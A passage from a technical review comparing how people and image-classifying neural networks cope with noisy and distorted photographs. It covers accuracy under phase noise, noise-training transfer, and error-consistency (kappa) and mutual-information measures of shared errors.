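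The best newer networks beat people on many distorted photographs without training on the distortion. Li and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, testing 19 people in a laboratory, mainstream vision networks, and two models that accept both images and text, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. All the people and models chose among 16 categories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five strengths of each distortion.

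| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitches | Brightness checkerboard | Geometric shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| EVA (vision transformer) | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
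| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 31.0 | 26.8 | 15.2 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 6.6 | 20.0 |

EVA's mean is 20 points above the average person's. Most of this lead comes from pictures with patches of altered brightness or partly covered objects. On mosaics and glitches, the average person did as well as EVA or slightly better. A vision transformer that had first learned to match photographs with captions reached a mean of 57.8%.

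The "best person" mean of 55.2% combines the best scores of different people, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions. Any single participant may not have scored that well across all six, which makes EVA's lead over individual people more convincing.

DenseNet161 scored less than half as well as the average person. This design and others could beat people on ImageNet-16H after fine-tuning, which is another sign that the ranking depends heavily on training, although the two tests also used different distortions.

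The older collection of distorted photographs is a better source for phase noise and pixel noise. It also has 16 categories, and it covers 65 combinations of distortion and strength, each with answers from four people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed this collection and compared people with convolutional networks, vision transformers and image–text models.

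They also replaced the noise settings with a common scale of how hard each condition was for people. For this they converted each person's accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ is the mean logit on the distorted pictures, $\bar{l}_{ud}$ is the mean on undistorted ones, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation between people on the undistorted pictures. On this scale, a fall from 96% to 90% counts for as much as one from 60% to 36%. The scale makes it possible to compare blur with phase noise, for example.

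The models were usually more accurate than people under the mildest conditions, but people often did better under strong low-pass filtering, a form of blur that removes fine detail. The pattern is reversed in ImageNet-16H, where people lead at light noise and the fine-tuned networks lead at heavy noise. Whether people gain or lose the lead as distortion increases therefore depends on the type of distortion and how the networks were trained.

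Progress on ordinary noise also doesn't guarantee equal progress on phase noise. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) gives networks a relative robustness score for each type of distortion, where higher is better. ResNet152, one of the five designs in ImageNet-16H, scores 0.864 on noise and 0.484 on phase noise. ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network, scores 0.962 and 0.558, and the transformer Swin-L scores 0.957 and 0.549. All three score much lower on phase noise, but the highest achievable score there may be low because the strongest phase noise leaves almost nothing to recognize. There are also no human scores for comparison.

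The multimodal models of 2026 tolerate moderate pixel noise well. *Geometric Parrots* tested ten of them on spatial and physical reasoning, with noise up to a standard deviation of 40. Between clean images and the strongest noise, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 64.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 50.8% to 49.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 62.4% to 56.2% for Claude Opus 5, the largest drop of the ten. But if both experiments used the same pixel scale, the strongest noise in this test only matches the weakest that Dodge and Karam showed to people. The drops are also hard to interpret because accuracy was low even on clean images, and a model that already fails at the reasoning has fewer correct answers to lose.

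Small open models are less robust, and the newer ones are not always better. *What do your logits know?* compared three of them on yes-or-no questions about pictures of simple objects. Under distortions other than Gaussian noise, LLaVA-7B was the most accurate, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a more recent model, was the least accurate.

Neither of these 2026 comparisons tested people on the same noisy pictures, so they don't show whether people or models would be more accurate. Nobody appears to have published results for a current model on ImageNet-16H either. The experiment would be small, since the dataset has 4,800 pictures and human answers are already available for all of them. Until someone runs it, it is unknown at what noise level a current model would overtake people on these pictures, or whether people would still be ahead at any level.

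## Finding out why accuracy falls

Noise makes some pictures impossible to classify because it removes the information needed to classify them. It also causes errors on pictures that still contain enough information, because a person or a network uses that information badly. In a human–network pair, one partner can correct the other's errors only on pictures of this second kind.

### How the true category loses its lead

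Suppose a classifier gives each of the 16 categories a score for how well the picture fits, and answers with the highest. Noise makes every score vary at random. Let the 15 wrong categories have an average score of 0 and the true one an average of $d$, and let each score vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. To win with a score of $x$, the true category needs all 15 rivals to fall below $x$, so

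$$P(\text{correct}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{15}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of it that lies below $x$.

| Advantage $d$ of the true category | Chance of beating one given rival | Chance of beating all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 98% | 87% |
| 2 | 92% | 59% |
| 1 | 76% | 26% |
| 0 | 50% | 6.25% |

The middle column also gives the accuracy in a two-option task, which is why people can do well with two options at noise levels where they do very badly with 16.

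When the advantage drops by one unit, accuracy falls by 11 points at the top of the table and by 33 points between 2 and 1. Accuracy can therefore start to fall faster without any new cause. Based on error rates on ImageNet-16H, people's advantage falls from 3.2 at 80 degrees to 2.0 at 125, while the fine-tuned VGG-19's falls from 3.1 to 2.6. These figures are rough because the conversion treats all rival categories alike, but a noisy bear looks more like a dog than a keyboard.

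### When the test pictures are unfamiliar

In networks, noise can also shift the scores systematically, because training fits the weights to a particular set of pictures and the noisy ones may be unlike them. Suppose $d$ is 2 and the noise adds 3 to the "bottle" score of every picture. Accuracy across all 16 categories then drops from 59% to 26%, although the pictures contain as much evidence as before. Subtracting 3 from every bottle score would bring accuracy back to 59%.

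In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, ResNet-152 also favored a few answers. Under strong uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to every pixel, it answered "bottle" almost every time. Under phase noise it favored "dog" and "bird". Drawing answers at random from the network's probabilities spread them more evenly but sharply reduced accuracy, presumably because it added randomness without removing the bias.

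The study consisted of twelve experiments with 82,880 human trials. Besides uniform noise and phase noise, the researchers tested grayscale, false colors, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), rotation, equalized pattern strengths and three versions of a distortion that scrambles a picture locally. Most experiments had five or six participants. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200. The researchers kept the exposure short to limit feedback processing in the brain, which has no equivalent in the networks.

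The three standard networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, did about as well as people when only the colors changed, but did worse on all the other distortions.

To see whether training would close the gap, the researchers trained networks based on ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at an intermediate strength of each distortion.

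| Test pictures | People | Network trained on clean color photographs | Network trained on the same distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast of 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 89.4 |
| Blur | 49.8 | 21.1 | 92.6 |
| High-pass filtering | 48.5 | 18.9 | 78.4 |
| Phase noise, 90 degrees | 57.4 | 23.3 | 81.4 |
| Rotation, 90 degrees | 78.5 | 36.5 | 89.0 |
| Uniform noise | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | not tested | 6.1 | 79.4 |

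Each specialized network beat people on its own distortion, but the benefit rarely carried over to other distortions. Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to people, yet the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise got only 10.2% right on uniform noise, and the one trained on uniform noise got 6.2% right on salt-and-pepper noise, which is no better than guessing. The network trained on uniform noise also got only 8.1% right on clean color photographs. All its training pictures had been gray and low in contrast.

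Adding variety to the training did not solve this. One network trained on clean color and grayscale photographs, plus every kind of picture in the table except those with uniform noise. It got only 11.0% of the uniform-noise pictures right. A network trained without salt-and-pepper noise instead got 13.6% of the salt-and-pepper pictures right.

### Does training on one noise help with another?

Later experiments found more transfer. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on pictures, half of which had added Gaussian noise. With a well-chosen noise strength, the network outperformed almost all earlier methods on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, and the gains extended to corruptions other than noise. They note that the 2018 training had used far stronger noise.

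Strength can't be the whole explanation, though. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, also trained VGG-19 on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures with heavy Gaussian noise, and it then performed well on salt-and-pepper noise. In both these studies the networks had already been trained on clean photographs, whereas the 2018 networks were trained from scratch. That may be the more important difference, but none of these experiments isolates it.

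Jang and colleagues also scrambled phases to make noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs, then added it to the picture. This noise is close to the phase noise in ImageNet-16H, which in effect fades the original and covers it with random texture. Training on Gaussian noise alone did not help with this textured noise, and vice versa, so a network that has to work on phase noise probably needs to train on very similar noise.

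Training only on noisy pictures made VGG-19 worse on clean ones, but mixing in clean pictures fixed this. Increasing the training noise beyond a certain point made the network learn less, even though the test included pictures that were just as noisy. A network's poor accuracy at the highest noise levels may therefore partly reflect a failure to learn from such pictures.

### Which details people and networks use

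Ordinary networks may tolerate noise poorly because they depend on a wider range of detail than people do. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested this by adding noise to one band of detail at a time, from very coarse (1.75 light–dark cycles across the picture) to very fine (112 cycles). For each band, they measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%.

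Noise affected the 14 human participants mainly within a band one octave wide (an octave is a doubling of the number of cycles). For the 76 networks, the band was 2.3 to 6 octaves wide. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to affect a person much can therefore still cause a network to make errors.

The estimate of the human bandwidth is less certain than it looks. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.5 octaves for the same 14 people, using a different definition of width, and about four octaves for networks. It also puts the center of the human band at about 19 cycles, while the earlier paper put it somewhere between 28 and 56.

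The 2026 study also scanned the brains of ten people while they looked at noisy pictures. The researchers tried to identify the object in each picture from brain activity at successive stages of the visual system. At every stage, noise interfered most in a frequency band about two octaves wide, but the last stage tolerated eight times as much noise power as the first. This suggests that the brain selects early which details to use, then gradually reduces the effect of noise on them.

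*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that making networks use the same band as people would not make them more robust. Among networks that had learned to imitate human brain activity, those that relied more on the band from 28 to 56 cycles were better at resisting adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture computed to cause an error (rank correlation 0.98). But pushing other networks toward that band directly, by scrambling the phases of all other detail in some of the training pictures, made them less resistant to attacks. Pushing networks toward very coarse detail helped only a little.

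The strong correlation was therefore probably a side effect of imitating the brain. That conclusion is tentative because resistance to computed attacks differs from resistance to random noise, and because the researchers may have targeted the wrong band. A band of 1.5 octaves centered on 19 cycles runs from about 11 to 32 cycles, which barely overlaps with theirs.

A wide band might even help with phase noise. Phase noise weakens coarse and fine patterns in the same proportion, so it leaves no clean part of the range for people to rely on. An ideal classifier would use the information that remains at every scale. A network that has learned to do this could get more information from such an image than a person, who uses a band an octave and a half wide, but nobody appears to have tested this on ImageNet-16H.

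### How closely noise-trained networks resemble people

Jang and colleagues first compared 20 people with eight ordinary networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories. They mixed the photographs with noise and measured what proportion of the mixture had to be photograph for accuracy to reach 50%.

| | Gaussian pixel noise | Textured noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Ordinary networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

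People needed less of the picture than the networks did under both kinds of noise. Textured noise was harder than pixel noise for people, but the reverse was true for the networks. This fits the 2018 experiments, in which people's lead was smaller on phase noise than on uniform noise.

After training on clean pictures and both kinds of noise, VGG-19 beat all 20 people on both kinds of noise. Like people, it found textured noise harder than pixel noise. Measurements inside the network partly explain this. In the ordinary VGG-19, the disturbance from noise grew from layer to layer. After the noise training, the disturbance from pixel noise shrank considerably through the layers, but the disturbance from textured noise hardly shrank. Independent errors in neighboring pixels tend to cancel when a network combines them, but textured noise affects whole groups of pixels together, so less of it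 cancels.

The researchers ran a second experiment to find out whether the trained network also struggled with the same pictures as people. Twenty people watched each photograph emerge slowly from pixel noise and stopped it when they thought they could name the object. They earned more for correct answers given under heavier noise.

The noise level at which people recognized each picture correlated at 0.53 with the level at which the noise-trained network did. The correlation was 0.24 for a version of VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures. The averages of two random halves of the human group correlated at 0.94. Based on the squares of the first two correlations, the noise-trained network accounts for about 28% of the variation between pictures, and the other network for about 6%.

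That is a real improvement but still far from human agreement. The comparison with 0.94 slightly disadvantages the network, because averaging over ten people removes most of their individual quirks, and a single person would match the group less closely. But the researchers left out roughly a tenth of the pictures, including those that a network couldn't classify even without noise, which may have raised the network's correlation.

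This result implies that training a network on noise could both help and hurt a human–network pair. The network becomes more accurate, but it may also make mistakes on the same pictures as people do, and so correct fewer of their errors.

### Limits on the human side

People can give different answers to the same image, whereas an ordinary network always gives the same one. Rafiei and colleagues showed each noisy digit twice, and people changed their answer for 36% of the images. At least one of two different answers must be wrong, so these changes alone imply an error rate of at least 18%. Changed answers were more common with heavier noise and under time pressure. The influence of the previous answer and shifts in attention and alertness probably contribute.

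In the score model, this variability adds to the spread that the image noise causes. If it contributes as much variance as the image noise, an advantage of 3 shrinks to $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$, and accuracy falls from 87% to 63%. RTNet, the network that Rafiei and colleagues built to imitate human decisions, processes a picture several times with slightly different random weights and adds up the evidence for each option until one reaches a threshold. This averages out some of the internal variability, but it can't remove the noise in the picture.

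Too little time to look could have a similar effect. In the 2018 experiment, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and got 57.4% right at 90 degrees of phase noise, while participants in ImageNet-16H got 85.9% right at 95 degrees. The short viewing time probably explains much of this gap, though the pictures and participants also differed.

Lapses are another source of error. Now and then a person looks away or presses the wrong button. If someone answers at random on a share $\lambda$ of the pictures, accuracy becomes

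$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-\lambda)\,P + \frac{\lambda}{16}.$$

Lapses on 4% of pictures would lower accuracy from 93.5% to 90.0% at light noise, and from 62.5% to 60.2% at heavy noise. Because lapses at a constant rate lower accuracy more at light noise, they can't explain why people's accuracy falls faster than that of fine-tuned networks. Lapses could explain this only if people also gave up more often on hard pictures.

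Lack of practice with phase noise is a better candidate explanation. Jang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adults became much better at telling noisy faces apart over several sessions, and children's recognition of objects in pixel noise improved considerably between ages three and five. These findings suggest that practice would also help with phase noise, but it is unclear how much.

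When images are distorted enough, people just guess. In the human data that Xu and colleagues reanalyzed, accuracy was reliably above chance in 54 of 65 combinations of distortion and strength. In the most extreme conditions, where accuracy was at chance, people largely stopped agreeing on which pictures were hard. If some pictures had still been recognizable, different people should have tended to get those same pictures right.

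### What training can recover

If a classifier labels new pictures correctly more often than chance, the pictures must contain enough information for at least that accuracy. Its errors give only an upper limit on how much information the noise has destroyed, because a better classifier might avoid some of them.

The retraining experiment by Geirhos and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy training can recover under phase noise at 90 degrees. The network trained on clean photographs scored 96.7% on clean pictures and 23.3% on noisy ones, a loss of 73 points. Another network, which trained twice as long on a mixture of phase noise and uniform noise, reached 87.4% on the noisy pictures. Training can therefore recover about 64 of the 73 points, and lost information accounts for at most about 9. At higher noise levels, training should recover a smaller share because less of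 the original picture is left.

The amount of accuracy that training can recover also depends on the distortion. The large network that Li and colleagues fine-tuned was right on 93.6% of the pictures with vertical lines but only about two thirds of those with stickers, probably in part because the stickers covered the object.

The same reasoning applies to people in ImageNet-16H. At 125 degrees, the fine-tuned VGG-19 was about 18 points more accurate than people, so at least that many percentage points of their error rate were avoidable, unless the network had partly memorized the photographs during its original training.

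## Measuring whether people and networks fail on the same images

The error overlap between a person and a network can be high by chance. Two random guessers who choose independently among 16 categories overlap on 88% of images because both are nearly always wrong.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose a person is right on a share $p_1$ of the images and a network on a share $p_2$. If their errors are independent, both are right on $p_1p_2$ of the images and both are wrong on $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The overlap expected by chance is therefore

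$$c_{\text{chance}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Geirhos and colleagues subtract this from the observed overlap and divide the result by the largest excess there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Error consistency measures how much a person and a network fail on the same images. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, a measure of rater agreement introduced in 1960, but compares whether the two answers are right rather than the answers themselves.

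If two classifiers each label 80 of 100 images correctly, κ is 1 when they share all 20 errors, 0.38 when they share ten, 0 when they share four, and −0.25 when they share none. A lower κ is better for a human–network pair, and a negative κ means that each partner is more likely to be right on images the other gets wrong.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ using a model in which one classifier copies the other's result (right or wrong) on some images and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share of images on which it copies. A κ of 0.33 between two people then means that they behave as if one had copied a third of the other's results.

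The expected κ for two guessers is 0, but only if they guess at random. Two networks that answer "bottle" to every image make identical errors, so their κ is 1 even though neither recognizes anything. If one always answers "bottle" and the other always answers "dog", κ is −0.07. Networks trained without noise similarly end up giving only a few different answers, so a κ measured under very heavy noise may reflect only which answers those are.

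### How noise moves the limits of κ

κ corrects for accuracy but does not become independent of it. If a person is right on 90% of images and a network on 60%, they must differ on at least 30%, however similar their vision is. Geirhos and colleagues give the limits of the observed overlap as

$$|p_1+p_2-1| \;\le\; c_{\text{observed}} \;\le\; 1-|p_1-p_2|.$$

Putting these limits into the formula for κ gives the range of values κ can take at each noise level. The table shows these ranges for people and the fine-tuned VGG-19 on ImageNet-16H. Its last three columns show the headroom for three possible values of κ.

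| ω (degrees) | Chance overlap | Lowest possible κ | Highest possible κ | Headroom if κ = 0 | Headroom if κ = 0.2 | Headroom if κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81% | −0.12 | 0.94 | 8.9 points | 7.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 95 | 77% | −0.15 | 0.94 | 10.8 points | 8.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 110 | 69% | −0.23 | 0.76 | 11.9 points | 8.8 points | 5.7 points |
| 125 | 56% | −0.40 | 0.60 | 13.3 points | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |

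The highest possible κ falls from 0.94 to 0.60 because the gap between the two accuracies grows from about 1 point to almost 18. A drop in the measured κ across the sweep would therefore not prove that people and the network had started to make different kinds of errors. Noise does not lower the limit by itself. For GoogLeNet, which starts less accurate than people and later overtakes them, the highest possible κ rises from 0.79 to 0.88 at the two middle levels, then falls to 0.72.

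The headroom columns come from combining the definition of κ with the earlier formula for headroom:

$$\text{headroom} = \frac{(1-\kappa)(1-c_{\text{chance}}) - \text{accuracy gap}}{2}.$$

If errors are independent, heavier noise steadily increases the headroom, which is the accuracy that a perfect choice between the two answers could gain. At a κ of 0.2, headroom has almost stopped growing by 95 degrees. At 0.4, it peaks at 95 degrees and then shrinks. If κ rises with the noise, say from 0.2 to 0.4, headroom falls from 7.0 points to 4.4. So whether noise creates more opportunities for correction depends on κ, which can't be calculated from the accuracies alone.

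### Are people and networks really so different?

The best-known measurements of κ come from the study that introduced it. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. Ten people classified three kinds of pictures: line drawings, black silhouettes, and photographs that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. For the photographs that combined two objects, only the shape counted as correct.

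The networks were very consistent with one another, even more so than people were. The highest κ between two networks was 0.793, for a DenseNet and a ResNet, which have quite different designs. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, mean κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. Mean κ with people was 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.080 for AlexNet, which dates from 2012. The researchers concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

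The networks were far less accurate than people on two of the three kinds of pictures, which severely limits how high κ can be. A low κ therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network would complement a person well. The maximum possible values of κ below are calculated from the study's average accuracies.

| Pictures | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
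| Conflicting shape and texture | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

A κ of 0.068 is more than half the maximum possible in that comparison, though it is much smaller than 0.331. On the line drawings, κ was also close to zero, but almost no other value was possible. People and networks were more consistent with each other on silhouettes, where their accuracies were closest.

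The copying model allows a fairer comparison. Klein and colleagues extend it to classifiers with different accuracies, where κ equals the share of copied results multiplied by a factor that depends on the two accuracies. By that formula, ResNet-50 behaves as if it copied about 13% of people's results on the pictures with conflicting cues, while people behave as if they copied roughly 33% of each other's. The share is therefore about two and a half times as high between people, not five times.

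The study also found that κ between networks and people rose from 0.066 to 0.195 when the networks had learned to rely more on shape. Some of this increase may again be due to accuracy, because a network that relies on shape gets more of these pictures right.

### People agree more as noise increases, up to a point

None of those pictures showed the same noise at a range of strengths. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, measured κ at several strengths of the same noise. They tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and nine adults to find out whether people tolerate distorted images because they have seen so many of them. Of these, 48 children and three adults took part in the noise experiment.

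In each gray photograph, 0%, 10%, 20% or 35% of the pixels were turned black or white. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then pointed to one of 16 icons. To keep the children motivated, the experiment was a game in which they trained as a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide. They could also stop after any block of 20 pictures. Nobody saw the same photograph twice. The five networks ranged from VGG-19 to a model trained on 3.6 billion images.

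Without noise, error consistency (κ) between people and networks was at chance level. On noisy images it averaged 0.127, compared with 0.361 between people of different age groups. Consistency between people rose with the noise level and was highest among people of the same age group. A second experiment with a different distortion showed a similar pattern. The researchers say distortion makes differences in strategy visible, like a magnifying glass.

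Human consistency could rise with noise even if the way people see stayed the same. Suppose noise makes some pictures impossible for everybody, and people also slip at random on 4% of the rest. Then κ between two people is 0.32 if 2% of the pictures are impossible and 0.88 if 30% are. When there is little noise, most errors are random slips, and different people slip on different pictures, so κ is low. The selection of photographs probably strengthened this effect, because the researchers kept only those that at least two adults had recognized in earlier experiments, which removed many pictures that are hard even without noise.

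Some of the agreement between children may also come from vocabulary rather than vision. The 4- to 6-year-olds recognized only 36% of the clocks in clean images, while adults recognized 97%. Two young children who both struggle with clocks will fail on the same pictures regardless of the noise.

Networks were not very consistent with one another in this experiment, with a mean κ of at most 0.18. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that networks make nearly the same errors. The κ was probably low because Huber and colleagues chose networks trained on very different amounts of data. VGG-19 failed badly under noise, while the most robust models sometimes beat people, and networks whose accuracies differ this much can't have a high κ. Differences in accuracy probably also lower the κ of 0.127 between people and networks, at least for the weaker networks.

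Consistency between people rises with noise only up to a point. Xu and colleagues, who sorted distorted pictures by how hard they were for people, found that κ between people was fairly similar across distortions of moderate difficulty but dropped sharply under strong phase noise and strong uniform noise. This makes sense if moderate noise makes the same pictures hard for everyone, while extreme noise leaves people guessing independently. People in ImageNet-16H are still right on 60% of pictures at 125 degrees, so they are far from guessing, but they may already be past the point where their consistency is highest.

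### A test of dependence on ImageNet-16H

Kerrigan and colleagues looked for shared errors in ImageNet-16H itself, using conditional mutual information instead of κ. Given that a picture shows a bear, for example, this measures how much the person's answer still reveals about the network's answer:

$$I(M;H\mid Y)=\sum_y p(y)\sum_{m,h}p(m,h\mid y)\,\log_2\frac{p(m,h\mid y)}{p(m\mid y)\,p(h\mid y)}.$$

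Here $Y$ is the true category, $H$ the person's label and $M$ the network's. The result is in bits and is zero if the two answers are independent within every category. Their method of merging answers assumes this independence.

| ω (degrees) | People and VGG-19 | People and GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.119 bits | 0.121 bits |
| 95 | 0.174 bits | 0.161 bits |
| 110 | 0.230 bits | 0.260 bits |
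| 125 | 0.314 bits | 0.364 bits |

On the small, clean photographs of CIFAR-10, the values were only 0.030 to 0.043. The researchers described the dependence in ImageNet-16H as weak, but stronger at high noise.

Part of the increase in the table must come from there being more errors under noise, rather than from people and networks failing more alike. When both are nearly always right, knowing whether one is right about an image barely helps predict whether the other is, because the other is almost certain to be right anyway.

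A rough calculation shows that an unchanging tendency to fail together could produce the whole measured increase in information. If κ between people and VGG-19 stays at 0.2 at every noise level, the information in whether each answer is right grows from 0.022 to 0.034 bits, a factor of 1.5. The rest of the information is in which wrong labels they choose when both are wrong, which happens on 3% of images at the lightest noise and 13% at the heaviest. If the person's wrong label gives a fixed amount of information about the network's wrong label on each of those images, this part grows by a factor of 4.4. The measured total grows by a factor of 2.6, which is between the two.

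The estimates are also biased upward. In a small sample, some combinations of labels occur more often than they should just by luck, and the formula counts this as information. For two independent classifiers, the bias within one true category is approximately

$$\frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of different labels that the two classifiers use and $n$ is the number of answers. The evaluation sets contained about 2,200 human answers per noise level, or about 138 per category. If the person and the network each use 4 different labels for pictures of bears, the bias is about 0.05 bits. If heavy noise spreads their answers over 7 labels each, it is about 0.19 bits.

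The formula overestimates the bias when many combinations are very rare, as they probably are here, so the real bias should be smaller. However, 2,200 answers to at most 1,200 photographs must include repeated pictures, and a repeated picture adds less evidence than a new one. A simple check would be to shuffle the human answers among pictures of the same category and noise level, recompute the information many times, and subtract the average from the original estimate. Shuffling removes any real link between the human and network answers but not the bias.

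A second test by Kerrigan and colleagues avoids some of these problems. For each category, they compared the network's average probability for the true label on all pictures with its average on the pictures that the person got right. If the same pictures were easy for people and the network, the second average would be higher. It was slightly higher in ImageNet-16H, particularly at heavier noise. Some dependence therefore seems real, but it is doubtful that it nearly triples from 80 to 125 degrees, as the information values suggest.

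### The same images or the same wrong answers?

An earlier study seems to show the opposite. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) found that the errors of people and networks diverged as noise increased. Five people and three networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) classified photographs with uniform noise into 16 categories. The study compared their confusion matrices, which are tables of how often a classifier gives each answer for each category of picture.

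People and networks were compared at different noise strengths so that their accuracy matched. Noise had to be six times as strong for people as for AlexNet to lower accuracy to about 17%. At about 80% accuracy, the confusion matrices of people and networks were very similar, but at 46% and 17% they differed in many places. Much of the difference came from the networks' growing preference for a few answers. At a noise strength where people were still right on 46% of pictures, AlexNet answered "bottle" 92% of the time and VGG-16 answered "dog" 63% of the time.

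This doesn't contradict a rise in shared errors, because a confusion matrix doesn't record which pictures a classifier gets wrong. Suppose a person and a network misclassify the same 20 bears out of 100, but the person calls them dogs and the network calls them bottles. κ is 1, but the confusion matrices differ. If they instead each call 20 bears dogs, with no bear misclassified by both, the confusion matrices are identical and κ is −0.25. In the 2017 study, when people and networks had matching accuracies, they were classifying different images, because the noise differed.

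Conditional mutual information rises whenever one answer helps to predict the other, even if the two answers never match. A network that answers "oven" exactly when a person answers "dog" would score high, and one that always answers "bottle" would score zero.

There is probably also a real difference between the two experiments, because the networks from 2017 had never trained on noisy images, whereas Kerrigan and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on a quarter of a million of them. A network that no longer recognizes anything can't share people's difficulty with particular images, but one that has learned to use what remains of the picture might. Comparing the networks with and without fine-tuning in ImageNet-16H could settle this.

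Xu and colleagues measured κ and how often two classifiers chose the same wrong category when both were wrong, using the same distorted images for both measures. Under moderate uniform noise, convolutional networks agreed well with people on both. Under strong uniform noise, their κ with people was close to zero, and across all the strong distortions they very rarely chose the same wrong category as people. This fits the 2017 result and also shows that networks that haven't trained on the noise differ from people in which images they get wrong, not only in which wrong answers they choose.

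As distortion increased, people also agreed less often on the wrong answer, and this agreement fell faster than κ. Moderate distortion often makes an image look like one particular other thing, so several people make the same mistake. Stronger distortion removes that resemblance, so the wrong answers people give for the same image vary more.

Networks can also make different mistakes from people on images without added noise, even when their accuracy is similar. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10 pictures with the answers of thirteen networks. The human labels were 82% to 83% correct, and the networks' answers were 85% to 90% correct. When a network was wrong, it tended to choose the same wrong category as other networks, but it matched people's wrong answers much less often.

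The networks resembled each other more than they resembled people, even though they had learned from human labels, including the mistakes. This held when the researchers trained them on different sets of human labels or used different network designs. Pictures that were hard for the networks were only slightly harder for people. As the networks' confidence rose from low to high, their accuracy rose about nine times as steeply as people's did. Pictures that people found hard, however, were also hard for the networks.

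When a person and a network both misclassify an image, combining their answers can sometimes still give the right one. It can't if the person calls a bear a dog and the network also puts most of its probability on "dog", so giving the same wrong answer is worse for the pair than giving different ones. κ doesn't distinguish between same and different wrong answers.

### How certain are measurements of κ?

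κ depends on counting fairly rare events, so it needs a lot of pictures. For two independent classifiers with equal accuracy, its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pictures. With the 1,200 pictures at each noise level of ImageNet-16H, the 95% interval is about ±0.06. At 125 degrees, an error of 0.06 in κ changes the estimated headroom for people and VGG-19 by 1.3 points, which is tolerable. But a single participant classified only about 50 pictures per noise level, for an interval of about ±0.28. That is far too wide to tell which person a network would complement best. Huber and colleagues accepted comparisons based on as few as 20 pictures, so only their averages over many pairs are informative.

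Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to obtain such intervals:

1. Draw as many pictures as the experiment had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each picture drawn, keep the two classifiers' results together.
3. Compute κ for this new sample.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

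In their simulations, the interval for a true κ of 0.5 is still about 0.2 wide at 400 pictures, roughly the difference between human–human and human–network consistency in an influential benchmark. Estimates also tend to be too low when accuracy is close to 0% or 100% and there are few pictures. If one of the two classifiers makes no errors, κ is 0 regardless of what the other does, which is another reason to distrust the chance-level κ that Huber and colleagues found on clean pictures.

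Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 pictures, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. In ImageNet-16H, people's accuracy is closest to 75% at 110 degrees, where they are right on 77% of pictures. At 80 degrees they are right on 90%, so κ is least reliable there, and a rise in κ between 80 and 95 degrees would be weak evidence of a real change.

### Newer networks

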